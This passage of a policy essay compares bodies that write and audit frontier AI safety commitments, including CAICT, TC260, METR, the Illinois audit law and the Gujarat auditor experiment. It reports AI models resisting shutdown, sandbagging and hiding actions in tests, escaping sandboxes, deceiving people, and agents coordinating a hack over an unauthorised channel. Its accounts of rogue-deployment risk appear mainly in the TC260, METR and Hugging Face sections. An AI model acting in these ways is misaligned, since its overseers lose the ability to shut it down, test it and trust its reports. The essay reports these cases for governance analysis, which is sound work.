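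This goes well beyond the Seoul commitments, which do not require outside evaluators. The weak point is that the developer picks the evaluators and judges whether they are qualified. A company that set demanding conditions could qualify for the second exception without breaking the Code.

The Code does not create a presumption of conformity, because only a harmonised standard can. But the AI Office can enforce the underlying duties with fines, whether or not a company has signed. The EU got detailed rules on severe risks in under a year by keeping the public drafts and comments of standardisation but not its formal committee. This is some evidence that, for frontier AI, the openness of standardisation is more valuable than the rest of its procedure.

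### TC260 and the Chinese regulator

A formal standards body can also be part of the state. According to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), China's Standardization Administration, a government agency, set up TC260. According to the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released that September, the committee organised specialist institutions, research institutes and companies to write the framework under the guidance of the CAC. Companies also help with drafting in Europe, but officials there may only advise the drafters, while the CAC guides a committee whose work supports the CAC's own regulation.

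The framework is not binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a "toolbox" and not a new law, and the CAC called the second a technical document of the committee when announcing it. Version 3.0 updates the same series and is meant to build consensus on good practice, so it presumably has the same status. Geopolitechs argues that the yearly updates let the CAC keep its influence over AI without issuing new binding rules.

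Version 3.0 addresses loss of control much more directly than anything the AIIA's members have signed. TC260 warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that its pace and direction might exceed what people can foresee or control. One of the five guiding principles is to keep AI under human control at all times, through the same measures that Xi Jinping listed in July. The framework also calls for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic risks.

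TC260 gives examples from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. In some cases, a model trying to improve its test score broke out of its isolated environment and into real outside systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests work. Western researchers have the same worries, and here a Chinese standards committee sets them out under a regulator's guidance.

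Other parts of the framework reflect the state's interests more plainly. It makes innovation the first priority and repeatedly warns about models that produce illegal information. The safety risks it lists include foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips and software. A committee more independent of the government might have treated those controls as a trade dispute.

The Chinese state also works through international standards bodies. In Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), an official of the State Administration for Market Regulation said the agency had led 29 general standards and coordinated 49 more for particular industries. Their subjects include data governance, smart cities and manufacturing. The official mentioned security and trustworthiness, but not weapons or loss of control. A government can therefore also have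 considerable influence over an ISO or IEC standard.

TC260 has addressed frontier risks in its plans sooner than in its detailed standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treated version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework as a roadmap for future standards and found growing concern in it about loss of control and the misuse of open-source models. The generative AI standards that took effect in November 2025 still put political content first.

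TC260 does not appear to have issued a national standard for checking whether a model hides its abilities or resists shutdown. If it wrote one, the CAC could require developers to run the test before launching a model. If JTC 21 wrote a similar standard, European developers could still comply with the law in another way.

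## The case for outside auditors and testing institutes

Even when a good standard specifies what to look for, someone has to carry out the review. Supporters of outside auditing argue that the reviewer should neither have written the commitments nor represent the companies that made them. A reviewer who wrote the commitments would have to admit to bad drafting on finding a clause that nobody can check, and one who represents the companies has to keep them happy. CAICT is in both positions, since it drafted the AIIA's commitments and runs the AIIA's secretariat.

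Developers that check themselves have an even clearer conflict of interest. At a workshop on outside testing, Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

The developers accept part of this argument. The Frontier Model Forum, their own association, agrees that outsiders can confirm a company's safety claims, test them by independent methods and supply missing expertise. But it recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate", and the developer decides when that is.

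Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to non-public information and to examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use. They propose four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of limited duration to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier AI. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, has founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for such audits.

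### Designing a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues described in detail how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They wrote for companies that commission a review voluntarily, as Anthropic and the developer G42 have promised to do. A company has to answer six questions, and the paper offers options at three levels of ambition for each.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
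|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and a firm that tests AI models | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| What do they see? | Organisation charts, board minutes and similar records | Also written procedures, internal reports and staff interviews | Also daily operations, system logs, test results and the models |
| How do they judge? | By the framework's own wording | By a short list of checkable steps | By a detailed list of checkable steps |
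| What do outsiders learn? | The public learns that a review took place | The public gets the overall result, and customers and governments get a summary | The public gets a summary, and customers and governments get detailed results |
| What follows a failure? | No delay to the company's plans | Delay of certain actions until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay of certain actions until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
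| When? | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

No single kind of firm has all the skills for the job. Homewood and colleagues rate the accounting firms highly for their experience of compliance reviews, reputation and handling of secrets, but low for knowledge of frontier AI. Firms such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous behaviour, have that knowledge but had never carried out a compliance review when the paper came out in 2025. They are also small, so a sudden rise in demand for audits could exceed their capacity. The two higher levels therefore combine different firms.

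Reviewers with more access can leak more information. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside firms caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access customer data at the bank Capital One. Companies can reduce this risk by logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive papers in a supervised room.

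Reviewers can take precautions too. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, animal codenames for unreleased models and a rule that only the researchers testing such a model may see what it writes. METR also tests and audits its security at least once a year and gets regular feedback from outside experts. One drawback of such rules is that METR's staff may not comment on a company based on what they have learned in confidence.

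Reviews also take money and staff time. Reviewers usually charge by the hour, managers have to negotiate the terms, and lawyers may need to supervise access to documents. Some of these costs are the same for small and large companies. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company do its own review first and appoint one person to deal with the reviewers. Donors have paid for much of the outside testing so far, but Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls this support unpredictable and insufficient.

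Even the comprehensive version requires fairly little of a company that fails. The company chooses beforehand which actions it would delay and which parts of the framework count as key areas, and it needs to act only on the findings it agrees with. Companies probably wouldn't accept more than this voluntarily, but it means a company could still release its model after a reviewer found a serious breach.

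### Checking a promise to red-team

The AIIA's signatories promise that red-teamers will test a model before each release or update. A reviewer would struggle to check this because the text doesn't define an update or a sufficient test. The method in Homewood and colleagues' paper restates such a promise as an objective and divides it into controls, which are steps that a reviewer can mark as done or not done.

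The objective here could be that no new or altered model reaches users until red-teamers have tested it and a manager has addressed their findings. Five controls would cover most of this objective.

| Control | Evidence to request | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company records every release and update | The release register and the server logs | Every change in the logs has an entry | A model went live without an entry |
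| Red-teamers test the version that users will get | Version numbers in the test records and the register | The numbers match | The team tested an earlier version with different safeguards |
| A plan sets the dangers, methods and number of attempts | The dated plan and the records of the attacks | The plan came first and the team completed it | The team wrote the plan afterwards or skipped part of it |
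| The team reports before the release decision | The report and the approval email | The report has the earlier date | The report arrived after the release |
| A named manager deals with every serious finding | Repair tickets, new test results and private interviews with red-teamers | Each finding has a fix and a new test, or a signed reason for accepting the risk | A serious finding is still open and nobody can explain why |

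A developer may update its models dozens of times a year, so the reviewer would check a random sample. Suppose a company made 40 updates and skipped the tests for four. A sample of 10 updates would miss all four about 30 percent of the time, while a sample of 20 would miss them about 5 percent of the time. The reviewer should draw the sample from the server logs, since a company could hide an untested update by leaving it out of the register.

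The interviews matter because documents can make careless work look orderly. A red-teamer might reveal, for example, that a manager cut the tests short to meet a launch date. But employees may keep quiet for fear of retaliation or of breaking a confidentiality agreement, so Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous channels and protection for whistleblowers.

Sometimes the reviewer will be unable to give a pass or a fail. For example, if a company changes the hidden instructions its chatbot receives but leaves the model alone, nobody can tell from the AIIA's wording whether that is an update. Reporting such a gap gives the company a reason to write a clearer promise.

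A company that passes on all five controls has kept its promise, but its model may still be dangerous. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers who try to hijack a model with hidden instructions succeed about half the time if they get ten attempts. A company whose plan allows one attempt per method could follow the plan exactly and miss many of these weaknesses. Only an adequacy review would examine whether the plan itself is good enough.

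CAICT could ask the AIIA's signatories for all of these records. Its website describes the practices only briefly, which would not be enough to assess any of the five controls.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has carried out some of the most detailed published reviews of a frontier developer's safety claims. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report, and supplied further evidence when asked. METR (2025) judged that the redactions were justified on balance.

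The next review, in March 2026, covered the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage by secretly working against the people it is supposed to serve. Anthropic showed METR five passages that it had withheld from the public, shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly but could improve some of the analysis. METR published its reviews of both the February and March versions of the report, so readers can compare them.

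The third review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Opus 4.6 cannot easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. AI research is a good early indicator for other fields, so the model is not close to automating those either.
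3. The risk from automated research is therefore very low.

The first step depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for the results to be informative. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 1 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45 percent.

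Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked them what they had meant, and METR warned that such selective questioning could push people towards answers that imply less risk. Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly. The original review, which METR (2026) summarised in May, classed this miscount as a significant issue.

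METR also objected to the third step. It argued that progress could still speed up dangerously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only set the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use, which had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of science. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of the survey and wrote a second version of the review to reflect the change.

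METR looked at the evidence behind a claim by a named company, Anthropic, found a misstatement and published it, which is far more than CAICT has done with its members' disclosures. However, the review came after the model's release, so it could not have affected the decision to release it. METR also judged whether an argument was sound, not whether Anthropic had followed its framework. No outside review of a frontier developer's compliance with a whole framework appears to have been published yet.

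Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, because the process was still a pilot, and a right to redact sensitive information, which it did not use. But it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if no report had appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

Outside reviewers also depend on what the company knows. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had reached other organisations' systems over the internet in January, during a test that was supposed to be offline. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that Anthropic traced the incident to a misconfigured test environment. METR had finished both of its reviews of Opus 4.6 before this discovery, so Anthropic could not have told METR about the incident during either review.

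A voluntary arrangement can also lapse. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, had the power to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised that nobody should deploy it because it deceived people so often. Anthropic believed it had largely fixed the problem by the time it released a later version. It had seen similar behaviour in its own tests, so Apollo's advice may not have prompted the fix, but the public learned of Apollo's objection because Anthropic published it in the model's system card in May 2025.

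### Four companies and one incident

METR has tried to reduce companies' control over publication. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it answers. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI agents internally.

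METR assessed whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run by themselves without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change within months as models improved.

The companies received a draft of the report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. They could, however, redact their own non-public information, and any of them could have left earlier without METR revealing that it had done so. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers therefore learn much less about each developer than about the industry as a whole. CAICT's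 anonymous test of coding models has the same limitation, but METR tells its readers what the companies could remove and why it accepted those terms.

The terms of outside investigations mattered again in the summer, when OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days' work at OpenAI's offices. Two of the three work for METR and one for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI, as noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes, but OpenAI could redact non-public information.

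On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* praised the investigators but criticised the terms of the investigation. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. Because they had many transcripts and little time, they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to read them, although one of those models had played a minor part in the hack. In one case, the model reading the transcripts did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. OpenAI paid for running the models, which the investigators said cost about $400,000.

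OpenAI let the investigators return twice when the original two days proved too short. But METR has since argued that a full investigation needs much more, including evidence of which training runs led to the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

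### Government testing institutes

A government can also employ the testers itself. A public institute does not need to win a developer as a client, and it may be able to use expertise and secret information that a private firm lacks.

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have shown that testing institutes can publish results about leading companies' models by name. They jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings in November and December 2024. The tests covered the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development.

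A test of a model's abilities cannot show whether the developer kept its promises. For instance, if an institute found that a model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, a compliance reviewer would still have to check whether OpenAI had put the promised safeguards in place.

The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 it published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models, again by name. NIST also helps write standards, and its *Outline* invites comments on a possible standard for testing AI. The United States thus has one institution that both tests models and helps write standards, as China does with CAICT, although NIST does not run an association of the companies whose models it tests.

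The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes outside evaluators as crucial if businesses and governments are to trust advanced AI. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public bodies whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now concentrates on the science of evaluation.

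The members are still discussing basic questions. The UK AI Security Institute points to a French paper on what evaluators should test first when time and computing power are short. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators publish enough for others to judge the quality of a test and, where feasible, repeat it. Evaluators may withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or train a model to pass the test. CAICT's anonymous scores would not meet this recommendation, because nobody can repeat a test without knowing which model was tested.

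### Annual audits in Illinois

All of these arrangements leave the developer some choice about whether to take part. Illinois has removed that choice for the largest companies with SB 315, a frontier AI law that the governor signed in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the only state law of its kind to require an independent audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the duty to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, such a developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The main rules are:

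- **Independence.** Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result.
- **Competence.** The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models.
- **Access.** The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that auditors work on its premises, take no copies and keep what they learn confidential.
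- **Report.** The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation, assess the company's internal controls and describe the methods and evidence. The lead auditor signs it.
- **Publication.** Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and the report itself, and send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and security information, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can.

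The act also requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the audit includes a compliance review of the kind Homewood and colleagues proposed. The publication rule goes further than the comprehensive version of their review, which gives the public only a summary. The act also bars developers from suppressing a critical report, which Anthropic could have done in METR's pilot, but it lets them make the redactions themselves.

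The act lets developers choose their own auditors. OSHA approves and inspects the laboratories that test electrical equipment, but no Illinois agency has to approve AI auditors. The competence rule does allow partnerships, so an accounting firm could hire specialists from a group such as METR. Whether enough specialists will be available by 2028 is uncertain.

Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and it is not obvious what those are for frontier AI. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the audit firm BABL AI, argues that an existing international standard, ISAE 3000, already covers the procedure. The standard separates the company responsible for the subject of an audit from whoever measures it, whoever commissions the audit and the practitioner who carries it out. BABL AI argues that auditors still lack agreed criteria that a safe AI system should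 meet. NIST's outline supports this, as it moves specific test methods to an appendix partly because some are immature.

This gap is less serious for Illinois because the developer's own framework and the text of the act supply the audit criteria. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without knowing what the ideal test would be. But the act sets no minimum for the framework's thresholds, so an auditor could not fail a company for tolerating too much risk.

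The act also does not require developers to wait for the audit before releasing a model. An auditor could find in December that a developer had skipped a promised test on a model launched in February. By then the model might have been in use for ten months, and the developer might already have replaced it.

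## Whom each kind of body depends on

Under the Illinois law, an auditor who reports that a developer broke its promises may lose that developer's business the following year. Every other kind of body that writes or checks safety commitments also relies on someone for money, access or permission to exist. Defenders and critics of state-linked associations disagree first about which of these bodies can publish unfavorable findings without losing that support.

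### Who pays and who is in charge

An industry association can operate without a ministry's backing. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, is a non-profit funded by its member companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes guidance on safety practice, supports research and helps its members warn each other about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. It does not certify their models or publish ratings of them.

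The table compares the forum with the two Chinese bodies, the European standards committee JTC 21, a private auditor and the UK AI Security Institute.

| Body | Who pays? | Who appoints its head? | Who may join? | Who decides what it publishes? | Who can close it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIIA | The state, at least in part | CAICT's president serves as secretary-general | Companies, universities and government bodies | The alliance, whose secretariat CAICT runs | In practice, its government sponsors |
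| CAICT | The state and probably clients | Presumably MIIT | Nobody, as it has staff and not members | CAICT, under MIIT's authority | The government |
| JTC 21 | National standards bodies and the experts' employers | The national bodies, through CEN and CENELEC | Experts sent by a national body | The national bodies, normally by vote | CEN and CENELEC |
| Private auditor | The developer or donors | Its owners or board | Nobody | Whoever the contract names, unless a law requires publication | Its owners, or clients and donors who stop paying |
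| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | The government | Nobody | The institute, within its agreements with developers | Ministers |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Its board, which represents the members | Frontier developers that meet its conditions | The forum and its members | Its members |

The finances of the two Chinese bodies are hard to trace. Luong and Arnold report that the AIIA receives financial support from the government. They also report that a government sponsor typically sets up a Chinese industry alliance, helps to pay for it and supervises its decisions. CAICT's 2021 guide to its services describes the institute as directly under MIIT and lists testing, certification and consulting for both companies and governments.

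Neither body appears to publish how much of its income comes from companies. If CAICT pays a large share of its testers' salaries from test and certificate fees, it depends on the companies it assesses, as a private audit firm does, as well as on a ministry.

One advantage the AIIA has over the Frontier Model Forum is that it depends less on individual members. It had 1,439 members in February 2026, so it could lose almost any one of them with little effect on its fee income. The forum had six members after Amazon and Meta joined, and a serious finding about any of them would concern a company that helps fund and govern the forum.

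The AIIA could easily do without a small start-up, but not without Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei or China Mobile. New America listed the first four among the vice-chairs of the alliance's council in 2019. According to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*, Gao Tongqing of China Mobile is vice-chair of the alliance's strategic committee, under the former MIIT vice minister who chairs it. All five companies have signed the AIIA's safety commitments.

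### Two directions of capture

A body that checks companies may favour them because they supply its fees, its experts or the models it wants to test. If a tester publishes a damaging result, the company may provide its next model late, or not at all. The body may also favour the state's aims because officials set its budget, choose its head and decide what it is for. Those aims may be industrial, such as helping national companies to grow, or political, such as keeping certain opinions out of a chatbot's answers.

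Most bodies depend more on one side, government or industry, than on the other. The Frontier Model Forum depends heavily on its members and little on any ministry. A private auditor depends similarly on its clients. A donor-funded auditor like METR does not need a developer's fee, but it still needs the developer to give it access.

Government testing institutes depend more on the state. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. A government that wants services and investment from a developer has some reason to avoid embarrassing it, even if the government's testers do not.

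The AIIA and CAICT depend on both companies and the government. If CAICT found a severe risk in a model from China Mobile, a prominent AIIA member, warning the public would strain a relationship that CAICT relies on. China Mobile is also state-owned, and CAICT's ministry, the MIIT, wants companies to adopt AI quickly. SESEC reports that at the AIIA's April 2026 meeting, MIIT official Du Guangda described manufacturing as the main battlefield and application as the key driver. Safety governance was also among the ministry's priorities, but a public warning could slow the adoption Du called for.

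The two pressures do not always coincide. If the ministry wanted to discipline a company, CAICT could probably be harsher than an auditor that the company pays. The state can also give an alliance power over its members. Luong and Arnold found that companies had to take part in Hangzhou's local technology alliance to qualify for certain research subsidies, and that Wuhan reserved some of its AI investment subsidies for projects with alliance participation. A small company that needs such money has much more reason than Alibaba to answer an alliance's questions.

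A body that leans towards its government may still readily publish bad news about foreign companies, or about domestic ones that have fallen out of favour. The American institute's critical report on DeepSeek suited American industry, so it is weak evidence of the institute's independence. The tests that the American and British institutes ran jointly on models from Anthropic and OpenAI are better evidence, since both governments had reasons to stay on good terms with those companies.

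### CAICT's five roles

CAICT is unusual because it does almost every job except enforcement. Each job gives it a reason to avoid a particular kind of finding.

| Role | What CAICT does | What it would be awkward to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter of promises | Wrote the 2024 commitments and led work on the 2025 framework | A promise is too vague for anyone to check |
| Secretariat to the signatories | Runs the AIIA's daily business | A leading member broke its promise |
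| Standard-writer | Leads work on a standard for managing AI risk | A company can meet the standard and still release a dangerous model |
| Tester | Runs the AI Safety Benchmark and the tests of coding models | An earlier test missed a serious danger |
| Issuer of certificates | Certifies products that companies register for testing | A certified product turned out to be unsafe |

CAICT also helps the state write policy. By its own count in the 2021 guide, it had taken a leading part in supporting the drafting of 17 national and 112 ministerial documents since 2013, across all its subjects and not just AI. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that CAICT experts often publish articles setting out MIIT's views on current issues. If CAICT criticised the ministry's approach to AI safety in a report, it might therefore be criticising a policy it had helped draft.

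The boundaries between these roles are hard to see from outside. MIIT's "key laboratory" for evaluating AI is housed within CAICT, and an expert consulted for *Chinese AISI Counterparts* said that it does technical work under CAICT's management. The laboratory's website is part of the website of the AIIA, an alliance that AI Frontiers calls "a part of CAICT". Moving the checks to CnAISDA, the network that released the 2025 framework, would not make them independent of the state. CAICT is also a member, and DigiChina notes that all member institutions are subject to state supervision.

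SESEC reports that the AIIA, MIIT's committee for AI standards and a third body that prepares drafts agreed in April 2026 to work together on standards from start to finish. By then, the ministry's committee had issued 23 standards and had 261 more in preparation or under study. This cooperation should help good ideas reach companies faster. It also gives a company with influence in the AIIA an early chance to shape the requirements that its products will later have to meet.

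### The reply that combined roles help

Defenders of the arrangement can answer that combining the roles improves each of them. People who have watched attacks succeed know what a standard ought to require, while a committee that never tests anything may write requirements that sound strict but catch no problems. CAICT's findings can also reach regulators quickly. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* explains that MIIT co-signs the CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them, often through CAICT and industry standards bodies.

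They can also point to what CAICT has published. It rated two of the 15 coding models from Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek high-risk, which a body that only wanted to flatter the industry would not have done. It has also sometimes named a model, as when it and Ant Group found sensitive material in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. According to ChinAI, CAICT's report on that test also covers a flaw that Peking University researchers found in R1. The phrase "the distance between two paths in a tree" or random characters could make the model reason endlessly.

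These examples show that a Chinese state institute can name a well-known Chinese model when it publishes a flaw. But neither flaw was a severe risk, and neither finding was that DeepSeek had broken a promise. Ant, CAICT's partner in the first test, also had an interest in the result, because it develops its own models and Alibaba owns about a third of it. When CAICT reported results on severe misuse for 15 models, nine of them from Alibaba, it left out the models' names.

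The reply about expertise is a sound reason for testers to advise the people who write standards, but not for the same institute to run the companies' association or decide whether the companies' test results become public. CAICT could keep its testers and its access while somebody else took over the AIIA's secretariat. It could also adopt a rule of publishing every completed test by name, so its managers would not have to decide case by case whether to offend a member.

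### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants likely to pollute heavily to hire and pay a private auditor. The auditor measured pollution three times a year and reported to the plant and the regulator. On paper, the scheme had strong safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

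In practice, nobody trusted the audit reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of them under a new system with four parts:

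1. **Random assignment.** The researchers chose the auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. **Central payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool instead of a fee from the plant.
3. **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

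The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges secretly back-checked some of them too, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported under each system with the plants' actual air and water pollution.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85 percent of readings were within the legal limit, but back-checks found that only about 56 percent were. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a very low one. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

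Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more violations at the plants in the new system. The improvement therefore came at least partly from the change in incentives, not only from attracting more honest firms.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. Nearly all of the clear improvement was in water pollution. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

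However, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The cuts in pollution came from the worst plants, probably because honest reports changed what plants did mainly where a severe penalty was likely. The regulator threatened closure or ordered a power cut in less than 10 percent of cases when a reading was under one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases when it was over ten times the limit.

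Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant in the new system got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this part had its own effect. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. The results persuaded the regulator, which made random assignment compulsory in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research centre whose affiliates ran the experiment.

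### What carries over to AI

Illinois lets developers choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Illinois law bans fees that depend on an audit's result, but a developer that dislikes a report can hire a more lenient auditor the next year, so auditors still have a reason to please their clients. Gujarat required auditors to be qualified and to rotate, and threatened to disqualify them, but these measures did not overcome that incentive. Illinois does require developers to publish the reports, which may discourage auditors from making claims that a former employee could disprove.

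A state agency could easily copy central payment by charging each large developer a fixed fee and using the money to pay auditors. Back-checks would also suit compliance reviews. If a developer promised to red-team every release, for example, a second team of auditors could draw its own sample from the server logs and see whether it reached the same conclusions as the first. The agency could then pay more to auditors whose findings the second team confirmed.

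Random assignment would be harder in frontier AI because there are few developers and qualified auditors. In Gujarat, an audit team could take up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a separate one-in-five chance of a back-check, a team with 15 plants would have about a 96 percent chance of facing at least one. An AI auditor with two clients would have only a 36 percent chance, so an agency might have to repeat part of every audit.

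Developers also have a legitimate reason to care who reviews them. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company vet its reviewers much as it vets new employees, because they may see material that a rival or a foreign government would like to steal. A company could misuse such vetting to reject a strict auditor. A government could address this by clearing a pool of auditors in advance and assigning them at random.

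Some features of the Gujarat experiment do not yet carry over to AI. The back-checks worked because two competent teams could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet and expect similar results. Adequacy reviews of AI have no comparable measurement. If two teams disagreed about whether a model could help to build a weapon, they might both have done honest work with different tests, so paying for agreement could reward auditors for using the same flawed method. Gujarat also had legal limits on pollution and a regulator that sometimes cut off a plant's electricity. Without a likely penalty, more truthful audits might inform the public about AI developers but leave the developers' behavior unchanged.

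The experiment also addressed only capture by the plants being audited. Its auditors came to depend instead on a scheme run with the regulator, which wanted accurate readings. CAICT's testers may already depend little on any single company's fees. But if their ministry, MIIT, would prefer not to hear bad news about a national champion, paying them from a central fund will not help, because the ministry would control the fund. People who do not answer to MIIT, such as university researchers with the right to publish, would have to do the back-checks.

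### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A body would show its independence most clearly by naming a powerful member, without that company's consent, in a published finding that it had failed to control a severe risk or had broken a safety promise. For CAICT, that member would have to matter to the alliance and the ministry, as Alibaba, Huawei and China Mobile do. A report on a small start-up or an American rival would be much weaker evidence.

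CAICT could quickly produce evidence of its testers' independence by naming the two high-risk coding models. If one of them belonged to Alibaba, observers could see whether the company kept supplying models and whether CAICT published the next bad result as openly. A single publication might only mean that the ministry had approved it, so observers would need to see several, about companies with different relations to the state, before concluding that the testers could decide for themselves.

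No other kind of body has fully passed this test either. METR criticised Anthropic by name, but only under terms that gave Anthropic a veto. In its later report on four developers, METR tried not to invite comparisons. The British institute's named results concern what models can do, not whether their developers kept their promises. The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have published an adverse finding about any of its members.

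## What happens when a promise is broken

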